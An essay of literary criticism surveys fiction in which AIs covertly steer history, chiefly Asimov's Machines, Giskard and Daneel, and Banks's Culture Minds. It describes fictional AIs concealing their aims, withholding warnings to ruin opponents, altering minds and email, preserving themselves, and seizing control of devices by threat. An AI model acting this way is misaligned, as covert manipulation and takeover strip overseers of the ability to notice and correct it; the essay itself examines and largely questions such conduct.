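# Stories in which an artificial intelligence secretly steers history by small interventions

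## What these stories have in common

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a computer plans the economy of Asia. It does not warn Rama Vrasayana, who runs an iodine plant, to modernise or merge before a more efficient competitor opens in the same city. His plant goes into receivership, and he takes a lesser job with the competitor. The official who recounts this finds the missing warning curious but does not pursue it. The roboticist Susan Calvin later concludes that the computer deliberately withheld the warning to move Vrasayana to a post where he could do no harm.

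In these stories, an artificial intelligence secretly directs human affairs through many minor changes instead of by force. *Hidden steering* here means directing a society's course without most of its members knowing, and a *steering machine* is the AI, or machine-like god, that does it. A *small intervention* is a change that looks minor or accidental at the time, such as a delay, a misplaced object or a reworded message. In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), for example, the AI edits office email. An act has *deniability* if people can explain it as chance, error or someone else's choice. *Open action* is influence that people recognise as the machine's own, from public commands to violence.

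Smallness and deniability often go together, but an event can have one without the other. Elsewhere in "The Evitable Conflict", a cave-in on a canal project in Mexico is serious enough to cause a scandal and help put the work two months behind. The computer seems to have altered only the answer to a calculation, and the engineer, Francisco Villafranca, insists that it first gave a different answer. His superior does not believe him. A recalculation shows that Villafranca's figures ignored the effect of heavy rain, a man in his position would naturally blame the computer, and he belongs to a society that opposes such computers. His membership discredits his complaint, though it might have supported it, since it also gives the computer a motive to be rid of him.

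The stories also differ in how much the public knows. Everyone on Asimov's future Earth knows that the Machines, the four regional computers, plan production, but not that they also use the plans to push particular people out of influential jobs. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the public does not know that the surveillance AI at the centre of the plot exists. Both count as hidden steering, though Asimov's story is harder to classify because his characters have knowingly handed over a great deal of control.

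### Four tests

A work belongs to this group if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent is a machine or a machine-like god.
2. It aims at large outcomes, such as peace, the survival of a species or the fall of a government.
3. Its single acts look minor.
4. Most of the people whom those acts affect never learn of them.

Stories about secret rulers form a much larger genre, and in most of them the ruler is not a machine. SF Encyclopedia's *Secret Masters*, an entry on small, anonymous groups or individuals who secretly run the world, calls the benevolent ones "Secret Guardians". Its examples include the Bavarian Illuminati, a peculiar family that secretly controls a town's utilities, and the ants of a Fredric Brown story. It notes that the rulers in science fiction usually prove to be aliens. The only AI it mentions, in Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas* (1977), assists its maker, who more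 or less runs the world. The entry includes Asimov's Second Foundation, a hidden society of humans, but not his Machines. This may partly reflect how the encyclopedia sorts its themes, but it suggests that stories about machines that secretly steer history are a late variation on an old plot.

The variation changes how the secret can hold. A cabal has to recruit people, and people talk. A machine that already runs the mail or the factories can act through them without an accomplice, and nobody thinks it odd that the machine is there. (Many of the stories give it human helpers all the same, and the helpers are often how the reader gets to see anything.)

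The requirement of a large aim excludes some detailed portrayals of small, deniable acts. In *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About*, Alberto imagines an Alexa home assistant that is out to hurt its owner. It recommends a seven-hour film so that he falls asleep on the sofa, then raises the thermostat by one degree every two hours from three in the morning, monitoring his wristband to make sure he doesn't wake. It turns the fridge back on five minutes before his alarm. By the time he looks around, the air conditioner reads a normal 22°C. The scenario illustrates deniability well, since each reading is normal by the time he could check it, but it is excluded because the AI targets only one man in his flat. Naomi Kritzer's short story "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) is a borderline case because its AI, which works inside a search engine, helps people one at a time but can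 reach anyone who searches.

The requirement that people not know they are being steered excludes stories in which they knowingly give up control, such as *Life on Claude Nine* (Babuschkin, 2026). In it, a software engineer named Ivan sets up Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft replies to his email, intending to review and approve them. He then automates his programming, and later builds tools that make Claude itself work better. One morning he finds that Claude has reworked a system overnight without being asked. He can see that the new version is better, so he keeps it. Claude starts to propose projects, Ivan says yes almost automatically, and eventually he realises that he is only approving Claude's plans.

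Claude hides none of those steps from Ivan, but Ivan can no longer judge them because the code has grown too complex for him to hold in his head. Control can evidently pass to a machine through open suggestions alone, so stories of hidden steering have to be identified by what people know rather than by who is in control.

### Open machine rule

In the more familiar plot, the machine rules openly, which is easier to dramatise. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, an American defence computer that controls the nuclear arsenal joins with its Soviet counterpart, gives orders to governments and enforces them with missiles. Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors.

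Colossus is a more useful comparison for Asimov's Machines than Skynet, which wants people dead, because Colossus wants to end war, an aim the Machines could share. The characters in *Colossus* know who is giving the orders, so they can obey, bargain or plot, and they spend most of the story doing so. People who are steered secretly can do none of this until somebody notices a pattern, so stories about them tend to be told as an investigation or as a confession by the machine.

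An AI that rules openly can still be polite. *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a story on the web forum LessWrong, begins one August morning when Seth, who is dreading his college applications, picks up his phone and reads that he and his family are safe. The AI then says that it controls every internet-connected device on Earth and is, for practical purposes, responsible for the planet, which any news site will confirm. It can instantly make any person unconscious. It concedes that this is a threat and says it would rather he heard the honest version. For the next month, he must keep a charged device within reach or stay indoors near wifi. If he starts to stray out of range without a phone, he will feel a tingling and then something stronger. The AI also wants to hire human workers at high wages, with no penalty for refusing, and promises to answer any question honestly.

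Judging by its opening, the story belongs beside *Colossus*, despite what its title suggests. The title does fit the time before the messages went out, since an AI could hardly have taken over every connected device openly. But that AI needs secrecy only until it has won power, whereas one that steers history by small interventions needs it for as long as it steers. An announcement like the one on Seth's phone would make its method unworkable.

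### Older ideas behind them

The idea that a greater power guides events without showing itself is far older than computers. The Jewish and Christian doctrine of divine providence holds that God governs the world largely through ordinary events and people's own choices, which theologians call secondary causes. In Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him into slavery, but he rises to take charge of Egypt's grain and feeds them through a famine. After their father's death, he tells them that they meant him harm but God meant it for good, to keep many people alive.

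The Book of Esther comes closer to the machine stories. One night the king of Persia cannot sleep, so he has his servants read him the court records and learns that a Jew named Mordecai once exposed a plot against him and received no reward. He decides to honour Mordecai just as his minister Haman arrives to ask for Mordecai's execution, and from then on Haman's scheme to kill the Jews of the empire goes wrong. The Hebrew text never mentions God, so readers can take the sleepless night as providence or luck. The story works either way, which is deniability in the sense defined above.

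Believers in providence differ from most characters who are secretly steered, because they already believe that someone governs the world and are unsure only which events to credit to God. They also take God's goodness as settled, whereas a writer who puts a machine in that role has to leave its goodness open or give readers reason to believe in it.

A political version of the idea appears in the *Tao Te Ching* of Lao Tze, the founding text of Chinese Taoism. Chapter 17 ranks rulers by how their subjects regard them. In James Legge's translation, reproduced by Standard Ebooks, the people of the highest antiquity did not know that they had rulers; later ages loved theirs, then feared them, then despised them. When the earliest rulers had finished their work, the people said, "We are as we are, of ourselves!" Other translations make the weaker claim that the people barely know of the best ruler.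 The Chinese editions differ by a single character, so that in some the people do *not* know of the ruler, while in others those *below* know only that he exists. The godlike being in "Godfellas", a 2002 episode of the animated comedy *Futurama*, makes a similar point when it explains why people should not be sure that it has helped them.

Lao Tze's best ruler, though, goes unnoticed because he interferes so little, while a steering machine may intervene every hour and go unnoticed because each act is small. The commentary to another English version, *Dao De Jing*, reads chapter 17 as a scale of interference, from rulers who intrude so little that their existence passes into legend to rulers so intrusive that people despise them. The chapter is also about trust. In Legge's wording, rulers who lacked faith in the Tao lost the faith of their people, and the commentary finds the greatest mutual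 faith between the unknown ruler and his contented people. A machine that hides because people would object to what it does has no such faith in them, so it would be hard to defend by quoting this chapter.

### The main works

In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985) and the later *Foundation* books, the robot R. Daneel Olivaw can sense and adjust human emotions, and uses this power to guide humanity for thousands of years. Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) is about the Culture, a rich interstellar civilisation under the care of superintelligent AIs called Minds.

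| Work | Agent | Aim | Typical intervention | Who does not know | How the steering comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | The Machines, four economic computers | Protect humanity by keeping the economy in their own care | Omit a warning; change an answer | The public, officials and the people they displace | An official collects anomalies and Calvin infers the motive |
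| Asimov, *Robots and Empire* and later *Foundation* novels | R. Daneel Olivaw, a telepathic robot | Humanity's long-term survival | Nudge a person's feelings | Almost everyone in the galaxy | Olivaw explains himself to a few characters |
| Banks, *The Player of Games* | Minds and drones of the Culture | Bring down a cruel empire | Manoeuvre one game player into a tournament | The player and the empire's subjects | A drone explains afterwards |
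| *Futurama*, "Godfellas" | A godlike being in space, possibly part computer | Help people without making them dependent | Help that could pass for luck | Those it helps | The being talks to the robot Bender |
| Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* | ELOPe, an email program | Keep its own project going | Reword or send a message | The staff whose mail it changes | Engineers trace odd events back to it |
| Kritzer, "Cat Pictures Please" | An AI in a search engine | Better lives for its users | Put a useful result or advertisement in view | The users | The AI narrates the story |
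| *Person of Interest* | The Machine and its rival, Samaritan | Prevent killings; impose order on society | Pass on a number that identifies a person; falsify data | The public | Viewers know early; a few characters find out |

Most of these agents mean well, at least by their own account. The clearest exceptions are ELOPe, which looks after itself, and Samaritan, which wants obedience. In every work the steering comes to light, even if only to the reader. It almost has to, because readers who never learned of it would think the story was about accidents. Fiction is therefore a poor guide to how often real hidden steering would be discovered.

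Other kinds of evidence can answer questions that the stories cannot. A close reading shows what the machine in a particular work wants, does and conceals, and whether the plot gives any reason to believe what the machine says about itself. This is evidence of what an author imagined. Learning how common such plots are, or what audiences take from them, requires a survey of many works or people, and the results hold only for the works or people surveyed. A mathematical model can show under what conditions small changes are enough to steer a system, and how far ahead anyone could foresee their effects, but it cannot show that a real society meets those conditions. An experiment measures how one influence affected the people or AI models that took part, usually over a much shorter time than the machines in these stories have.

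## Asimov: deliberate errors, guided minds and the smallest sufficient change

Isaac Asimov wrote throughout his career about agents who secretly steer history. They were economic computers in 1950, human time travellers in 1955 and telepathic robots in the 1980s. His machines obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which engineers in his fiction build into every robot's brain. According to Roger Clarke, Asimov formulated the laws in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. He first published them in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

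A robot that obeys these laws is an unlikely secret ruler. It must follow human orders, and it cannot let one person suffer for the benefit of others, which anyone who steers a society will eventually want to do. Asimov's robots can steer society only once they interpret the laws more broadly than their designers did.

### The errors Byerley investigates

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when a federation governs Earth through four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern), each with its own Machine. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, brings Susan Calvin a list of irregularities. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. The mercury mines at Almaden, in Spain, have fallen short since the spring, and the hydroponics plant at Tientsin, in China, which grows yeast for food, is laying off workers.

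Byerley admits that the errors matter little in themselves. The surplus steel would meet world demand for a few days at most. But the Machines should not make mistakes at all, and he thinks peace depends on people's faith in them. He says earlier ages fought over religion, dynasties and colonies without settling anything. In his account, robots and space travel then made the quarrel between capitalism and communism pointless before anyone could settle it with atomic weapons. He expects the wars to resume if people abandon the Machines.

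The waste figures in the story support Byerley's alarm better than the incidents do. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the Eastern Region, says that waste there is less than one-tenth of one per cent of production. Byerley reminds him that it was nearer one-thousandth of one per cent in the Machine's first years. Ching blames growth, since the yeast industry has expanded twentyfold in ten years and has to keep up with fashions in flavour. But both figures are rates, so growth alone would not raise them. The rate may have risen almost a hundredfold, and Ching can explain that only by assuming that a larger system makes more mistakes per unit of output.

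Byerley rules out explanations one at a time. Vincent Silver, research director of the company that makes robots, tells him that the Machines correct themselves and cannot develop faults. Neither Silver nor any other human can check this, because the Machines are the tenth step in a series that began when mathematicians designed a brain that helped to design a more complicated one. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, tells him that nobody can feed the Machines false data, since they reject anything inconsistent with their other data. A Machine told to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit would give no answer.

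That leaves disobedience as the explanation, and Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of industrialists and other powerful men who resent taking instructions from the Machines. Its members turn up at nearly every site of trouble.

| Irregularity | Explanation on the spot | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| Steel surplus | None | The directors of World Steel, five of them Society members, who are losing their grip on the industry |
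| Late canal in Mexico | An engineer's faulty figures and a cave-in | Francisco Villafranca, a member, who resigned rather than take a lower post |
| Low output at Almaden | The owners may have ignored the Machine | Consolidated Cinnabar, linked to at least one member, which is selling the mines |
| Failed iodine plant in Asia | A more efficient competitor | Rama Vrasayana, a member, who now has a lesser job |
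| Lay-offs at Tientsin | Changing demand for strains of yeast | A few thousand workers, for a time |

Byerley concludes that the Society is ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make all applicants for executive or technical jobs swear that they are not members.

### Calvin's inference

Calvin points out that the supposed saboteurs have all done badly. Byerley replies that anyone who departs from the best plan gets a worse result, and that the saboteurs accept this in order to cause confusion. Calvin then argues that nobody can disobey the Machines in the way he imagines, because each act of disobedience becomes data for the next problem. A Machine learns how far and in which direction a particular executive tends to stray, and it biases its instructions so that his straying produces the intended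 result.

If a Machine wants 100,000 tons of steel from a firm whose directors overshoot every target by 10 per cent, it asks for about 91,000. The firm then makes about 100,000, and the directors believe they have defied the Machine. If the Machines correct for disobedience in this way, disobedience cannot explain the surplus in the story. Since Byerley has already ruled out faults and false data, Calvin infers that the Machines intended it.

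Calvin says the Machines are motivated by a broader version of the First Law. Because they work for all of humanity and not for any one person, no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the loss of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves for humanity's sake, although self-protection ranks last in the Three Laws. The broader law also permits acts that Asimov's original First Law would forbid, such as letting Vrasayana's business fail by not warning him. Calvin adds that a Machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number, which is why its victims lose influence but keep a livelihood.

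Calvin thinks the same law compels secrecy. Byerley once gave a Machine its own decision about steel, along with the actual results, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought the Machine might be unable to answer a question that implied it could harm someone. Calvin takes the reply more literally, to mean that the Machine has an explanation but will not admit to it. Learning that the Machines were directing the future on their own initiative would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which a Machine must not do. People might also resist changes that were good for them.

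Calvin calls this a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and the story gives some reasons to doubt it. The dismissal of the workers at Tientsin doesn't fit her explanation well, because it harms no Society member. The workers may have lost their jobs as a side effect of a correction elsewhere (Calvin says early on that a wrong result from one Machine will spread to the others, which treat it as sound), but then the Machines are hurting thousands of bystanders to remove a handful of men. The Machines can also compensate for a director's disobedience only if it is consistent, and a director who knew about the correction and varied his behaviour at random would be much harder to allow for.

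Mackenzie gives another reason for doubt when he explains why the textile industry still employs human cotton buyers. They judge a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle, but they cannot say what they are testing, so nobody can turn their skill into data. The Machines therefore cannot grade cotton, yet if Calvin is right, they have enough data about people to work out which engineer to ruin and how he will react.

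Calvin makes one testable prediction, that Byerley will keep running into trouble if he tries to suppress the Society. Her theory gives the Machines a motive to shield their enemies, because a purge would hurt far more people than their own method does. The story ends before Byerley tries it.

### Whether humanity ever had a say

Byerley sees that if Calvin is right, then the Society for Humanity is also right that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had a say, because its future was always decided by economic and social forces it did not understand, along with climate and the fortunes of war. The Machines do understand those forces, so from now on every conflict is avoidable, or "evitable". Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

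Calvin's reply has some force as a comparison between two conditions. People do not lose much when a planner prevents a famine that would have happened whatever they wanted. But a drought does not move the water when people dig wells, whereas the Machines would anticipate such efforts and counter them. Calvin herself says that nobody can stop the Machines, because they will deal with any new opponent as they are dealing with the Society. People therefore lose the chance to notice that something is going wrong and do something about it, which they had even when they controlled very little.

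Her account of history is also too bleak. People invented robots, federated the world's governments and chose to follow the Machines' advice. If humanity had no say in any of that, it is hard to see what control it could have handed over to the Machines.

Calvin doesn't know what future the Machines are aiming at. The best one might be agrarian, she says, or wholly urban, or a caste society, or anarchy, and only the Machines can tell. In that case, no human could distinguish a Machine that had found humanity's good from one that was mistaken about it. She trusts them because the First Law binds them, although she has just explained that they have reinterpreted it. Even if good results could excuse the secrecy, on her account only the Machines could tell whether the results were good.

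Asimov seems to have leaned towards Calvin's view. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, an essay in the journal *SFRA Review*, finds that his fiction consistently presents centralised political power as good and perhaps inevitable. It quotes an article in which he reasons that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully will govern him, and votes for the bureaucrat. Calvin's argument is similar, with the Machines in place of the bureaucrat and war in place of the bully, except that Asimov's citizen gets to vote.

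In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his study of science fiction, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for thinking about the future. The theme may have appealed to him because the story is about a system that people consult for its good advice, with no villain or malfunction.

In "Evidence", the preceding story in *I, Robot*, a political opponent accuses Byerley of being a robot. Calvin later tells an interviewer that she thinks he was one, but nobody can prove it because he had his body atomised at death. If she is right, the only character appalled by machine rule is himself a robot, and the voters unknowingly put him in charge of the world.

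### The film version

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), the same reinterpretation leads to open force. VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer, observes that people wage wars and poison the planet, and decides that to protect humanity it must take away people's freedom and kill some of them. It controls the company's newest household robots through a data link, and one evening it has them order people indoors and attack those who resist.

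VIKI begins more discreetly. When the detective Spooner starts to investigate the death of the roboticist Alfred Lanning, a demolition machine wrecks a house hours ahead of schedule with Spooner inside, and his superiors readily believe it was an accident. But Lanning makes the film's most careful small interventions. Because VIKI is watching him, he arranges his own death and leaves a trail of clues that only someone as hostile to robots as Spooner would follow.

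The Machines in the 1950 story apply pressure gradually over some months and, if Calvin is right, direct it at a few people's careers. VIKI wants obedience at once, so everyone in Chicago can see what it is doing, and Spooner and his allies destroy it the same night. The change suits an action film, but it removes Calvin's question of whether control by machines might be wonderful, since hardly anyone would say that of the robots in the street.

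### Giskard's choice

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov named the broader law the Zeroth Law and showed that following it could harm a robot. The main robots steering events are R. Daneel Olivaw, who can pass for a human, and R. Giskard Reventlov, who is visibly metal. Giskard can sense and adjust emotions in people and other robots, and hardly anyone knows he can.

The First Law restrains Giskard, because tampering with a mind may injure it. He prefers to strengthen or weaken an existing feeling, and he avoids changes whose side effects he cannot estimate. His work is hard to detect because the person he has nudged experiences only a somewhat firmer version of their own opinion. He can also work indirectly. *R. Giskard Reventlov*, a biography of the character on the fan-written Asimov Wiki, describes how he wanted Earth's people to emigrate to other planets and, while visiting Earth,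 altered some of its robots so that they would make officials view colonisation more favourably. An official who later traced his change of mind would have found some helpful conversations with a robot, but no sign of Giskard's involvement.

The two robots work out a new rule, which Daneel states and names the Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It ranks above the First Law, so a robot may now injure a person for the sake of the species. Calvin had inferred that the Machines followed almost the same principle, but here readers see the robots themselves argue for it and find it painful to act on.

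An episode on the planet Solaria shows how much such a law depends on how its terms are defined. A robot overseer there attacks a visiting party, although the First Law should prevent it. According to Asimov Wiki's *Robots and Empire*, Daneel works out that the overseer has a modified definition of "human" that excludes most humans. Under that definition, the robot has broken no law. "Humanity" is a much vaguer word, and Daneel and Giskard have to define it themselves.

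Their test comes on Earth. Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, from Aurora, a world settled by earlier emigrants, want to stop Earth's people from spreading through the galaxy. They have a device that will intensify the natural radioactivity of Earth's crust until nobody can live there. Amadiro, who is old, wants it to work fast. Giskard disables Amadiro's mind but lets Mandamus start the device on a setting that will take 150 years. Giskard has concluded that Earth holds people back through crowding and sentiment, and that its slow ruin will force them outwards.

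Giskard's only physical part is that he does not stop a man from setting a machine, much as the Machine in Asia did not send Vrasayana a warning. Billions of people lose their home planet as a result, so how small the intervention looks at the time is a poor guide to its effect. The long delay spares most of them a violent death, and it also makes the event easier to mistake for a natural disaster or an old crime of the Aurorans.

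Giskard cannot be certain that he has done more good than harm, and the conflict shuts down his brain. In his last moments he passes his mental powers to Daneel, according to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire* page. A robot that obeys the First Law can see whether the person in front of it is safe, but one that obeys the Zeroth Law may have to wait centuries to learn whether it has helped humanity, and Giskard's brain cannot tolerate the wait. The Machines in Asimov's 1950 story show no such strain, perhaps because he never describes their thoughts, or perhaps because they are more certain of their calculations.

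Readers in 1985 knew that the gamble would succeed. Asimov's 1950 novel *Pebble in the Sky* already had a radioactive Earth and a galaxy full of people, so *Robots and Empire* had to explain an outcome he had fixed thirty-five years earlier. Giskard's success therefore counts for little as an argument. Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts*, a humorous essay, finds the novel's explanation of the radioactivity so unlikely that it proposes a rival theory, in which large numbers of robots irradiated the planet by thinking too hard.

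### Why protecting humanity takes a science of prediction

Daneel inherits Giskard's powers and his difficulty in applying the Zeroth Law. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set some twenty thousand years later, he explains that a robot can judge an injury to a human being because a human being is a concrete object, whereas humanity is an abstraction. To know whether an act harms humanity, he would have to compare the future that follows from it with the one that would have followed otherwise, for everybody. Without a way to do that, a robot following the Zeroth Law either cannot act or can justify anything it persuades itself is good for humanity.

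Asimov fills this gap with psychohistory, an imaginary mathematical science that forecasts the behaviour of very large populations. He had introduced it in the *Foundation* stories of the 1940s, long before he connected them with his robots. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but trillions of molecules together follow simple laws, and in these stories the same holds for the inhabitants of millions of planets. Hari Seldon, the inventor of psychohistory, foresees that the Galactic Empire will fall and that thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. He sets up a colony, the Foundation, where historical pressures should make it grow into a new empire after only one thousand years.

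Psychohistory works only if the population is very large and does not know the forecast, since people who knew it would change their behaviour and make it wrong. The Machines hide their purpose to spare people's feelings, so they could in principle reveal it to a public that took the news well. Seldon's successors cannot, because telling people would invalidate the method. They also have to deal with individuals whose effects do not average out, such as the Mule, a mutant who can control emotions and whom Seldon's equations did not account for. After he conquers the Foundation, a second, hidden group of psychologists has to push history back on course by adjusting minds, so the statistical science ends up relying on the personal intervention it seemed to make unnecessary.

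*Prelude to Foundation* (1988) reveals that Daneel was behind psychohistory from the start. The young Seldon has shown that such a science is possible in theory but thinks it useless in practice. A journalist, Chetter Hummin, warns him that Eto Demerzel, the emperor's chief minister, is hunting him, and urges him to hide and go on working. As Seldon flees between districts of the capital planet, he sees how varied they are and realises that he could use the planet as a manageable model of the galaxy. Hummin and Demerzel both turn out to be the robot Daneel, who frightened Seldon in one role and encouraged him in the other, and barely had to alter Seldon's mind.

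In *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel supplements psychohistory with Galaxia, a plan to join all life in the galaxy into one conscious organism. A single organism would be concrete, so a robot could tell when something had hurt it. In effect, he proposes to change humanity until the Zeroth Law can apply to it, though few people would recognise the result as the humanity he set out to serve.

The critic Donald Palumbo, in *Chaos Theory, Asimov's Foundations and Robots, and Herbert's Dune* (2002), reads psychohistory as a fictional forerunner of chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He finds a fractal pattern in the series, with similar plots recurring at larger and larger scales. The comparison works well for the structure of the books, in which one guardian after another turns out to have a more secret guardian behind it. It is looser as an account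 of Seldon's science. Chaos theory is best known for showing why detailed long-range forecasts fail, and Seldon's is good for centuries. (Whether anyone could forecast a real society that far ahead is a question for mathematics and not for Asimov.)

The television series *Foundation* (since 2021) keeps the name Demerzel but changes the character's position. Its Demerzel is a robot who serves a dynasty of cloned emperors, and the second season reveals that the first of them reprogrammed her to be loyal to his line. She provides the regime's real continuity by raising each emperor and killing those who go astray, so she steers the empire but is not free to choose its direction. Asimov's Daneel answers to no living person, which makes him both freer and harder to stop. At the end of the third season (2025), the eldest of the reigning clones destroys Demerzel.

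### Choosing the smallest change

Humans steer history in *The End of Eternity* (1955), so the novel fails the first test for this group of stories. It belongs here because it gives Asimov's fullest account of how someone might choose a small intervention. Eternity is an organisation outside ordinary time. Its members, the Eternals, can enter any century from the 27th onwards, except for a long closed stretch of the far future. When they alter what happens in a century, the rest of humanity lives in the altered history with no memory of any other.

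They divide the work. Observers report on a century. Sociologists and Computers (in this novel a Computer is a person) decide what ought to change and calculate the results, while Life-Plotters work out what will become of individuals. A Technician then finds and carries out the Minimum Necessary Change (M.N.C.), the smallest alteration that will produce the Maximum Desired Response (M.D.R.).

Andrew Harlan, the Technician at the centre of the plot, gets such a problem in the 2456th century. The Eternals want to reduce drug addiction, and a Sociologist named Kantor Voy has worked out a change that would do this but also kill a number of people. Harlan sees that moving a container from one shelf to another in a spaceship's engine room will have the same effect. Voy has missed this and is embarrassed. Harlan steps into the engine room, moves the container and leaves. A screen that had shown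 a busy spaceport now shows a rusting ruin, because the change has also removed a type of space drive from history. The Eternals had foreseen this loss and accepted it.

An earlier job of Harlan's shows the chain of causes more clearly. He jams the clutch of a vehicle in the 223rd century, so a young man misses a lecture on mechanics and never takes up solar engineering. This delays a simple invention by ten years, which prevents a war in the following century. Each step is ordinary, and nobody in the 223rd century could have connected the clutch with a war that, after the change, never happens.

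"Minimum" in this scheme refers only to the act, not its consequences. In the opening chapter, which VPM's *Excerpt* (2011) reprints, Harlan recalls a teacher's warning that one Reality Change may affect fifty billion people, and that a million or more of them may change so much that they count as new individuals. Other Eternals help to plan the changes, but they treat Harlan, who moves the container, as if he alone were responsible. They keep out of his way, and Voy flinches when Harlan's hand brushes his sleeve.

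Finding the right act also takes a person. The Threepenny Review's *Unearthly Powers*, an essay on the novel, points to a passage in which Asimov's narrator rules out mechanical computing because only a human being can find the right moment and method. This fits poorly with "The Evitable Conflict", written five years earlier, in which the Machines make such choices without help, though it agrees with Mackenzie's example of the cotton buyers. Asimov seems to have been unsure whether choosing a small intervention took calculation or intuition.

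In the novel, the effects of a change spread through later centuries and then fade, as if history tended to return to its course. Other writers of the period made history much more resistant to change. In a Fritz Leiber story that Library of America reproduces, the narrator mocks the idea that pulling up a shoot of Sumerian grain could wipe out America. Changes in the story die out fast under a "Law of the Conservation of Reality", and a recruit who goes back to improve his own life finds out how hard it can be to change events.

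If every change faded as quickly as Leiber's, small interventions would achieve nothing, and if every change grew without limit, nobody could foresee where it would lead. Asimov assumes a middle case, in which a jammed clutch can prevent a war and the disturbance later settles down. This makes Eternity's work possible, but it also means the Eternals must keep intervening, since they can never put history right once and for all.

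### What the Eternals choose

The Eternals change history by a precise method but with vague aims. Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the 482nd century with whom Harlan falls in love, asks what right they have to do this, and he answers that they increase the sum of human happiness. Mark R. Kelly's review of the novel in Black Gate, *Eternity vs. Infinity*, finds a central gap in the book because nobody settles who decides what counts as happiness or whose sacrifice is worth making. The Eternals' plan for the 482nd century supports his criticism. They consider the century hedonistic and too matriarchal, and they look forward to a version of history in which its pleasure-seeking women have become pure-hearted mothers. The Eternals, who include almost no women, have mistaken their own preferences for the result of a calculation, and Asimov may partly have shared those preferences.

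The Eternals also serve their own interests in smaller matters. *Time Control* (2010), a review, notes that they take technologies they want and then alter history so that nobody else has them, on the ground that the inventions would be too disruptive. People in different centuries request an anti-cancer serum, which the Eternals ration because letting everyone live would have its own effects. Laban Twissell, their senior Computer, once made a change that left his own son paraplegic.

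The most serious charge against the Eternals concerns the combined effect of their decisions. Noÿs comes from a far later era whose people can view many possible histories. She tells Harlan that in every history containing Eternity, the Eternals put safety first and keep removing space travel as wasteful. By the time humans reach the stars, other species have taken the galaxy. Humans return home, lose their sense of purpose over thousands of centuries and die out. No single choice caused this, and each change that made a century safer was defensible. The Eternals never weighed the long-term loss because it wasn't part of any one problem they were solving.

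Harlan has only her word for it, though he has seen enough harm to believe her, and the argument assumes that humanity's purpose is to spread through the galaxy. Kelly finds that vision almost repulsive today, given what people have done to Earth. Asimov held to it for decades. The first novel condemns Eternity for keeping people on Earth, and in the second, published thirty years later, Giskard poisons Earth to make them leave. The two books disagree about whether anyone should guide history, but both favor human expansion into the galaxy.

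Noÿs destroys Eternity by its own method. Her people looked for the minimum change that would prevent its founding, found several, and let her pick one in which she and Harlan stay together. Harlan could shoot her to preserve Eternity, but he lets her live, and Eternity has never existed. In 1932, she still has to send a letter to Italy that will start a physicist experimenting with uranium, so that the first atomic explosion comes in 1945 and space travel develops earlier. She says this will free humanity to find its own way, but it is also another small intervention that the people affected will never hear about.

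Asimov later suggested that machines had been involved after all. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), a character retells a fable about the Eternals, who searched possible universes for one in which humans would have the galaxy to themselves. In one version, the Eternals were robots who chose it to keep people as safe as possible and then shut themselves down. Asimov admitted in an afterword that the account does not quite fit the earlier novel.

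## Iain M. Banks: machine Minds that intervene in other civilisations

Asimov's robots hide from the people they look after, but the AIs in Iain M. Banks's novels mostly steer other civilisations, and their own citizens know in general terms that this goes on and are rather proud of it. Between 1987 and 2012 the Scottish novelist published nine novels and a few shorter works about the Culture, a civilisation with no money, no laws and no need for anyone to work. He described its background in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), an essay for an internet newsgroup. The Culture's thirty trillion people descend from seven or eight humanoid species and usually live for three and a half to four centuries.

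The Minds, the Culture's superintelligent AIs, run its starships and the artificial worlds where most of its people live. The Culture's citizens also include drones, which are robots of roughly human intelligence. The ships do not need humans, and Banks describes the status of the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with outsiders, finds and studies other civilisations and, where it thinks this wise, tries to change them. Special Circumstances, a small section within Contact, takes on spying, subversion and other dirty work. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, the narrator explains that the Culture can satisfy every desire of its people except the desire to feel useful, which Contact's good works satisfy. According to Banks's essay, the Minds have more curiosity than need, and want to explore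 and understand the galaxy. Because the Culture interferes partly to feel useful, it has a motive to think well of the results.

### From study to war

Contact sometimes decides not to intervene. In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), one of its ships studies Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, a crew member, wants the Culture to step in before humans ruin the planet, and a colleague proposes destroying it. Contact leaves Earth alone as a control to compare with the planets it does change.

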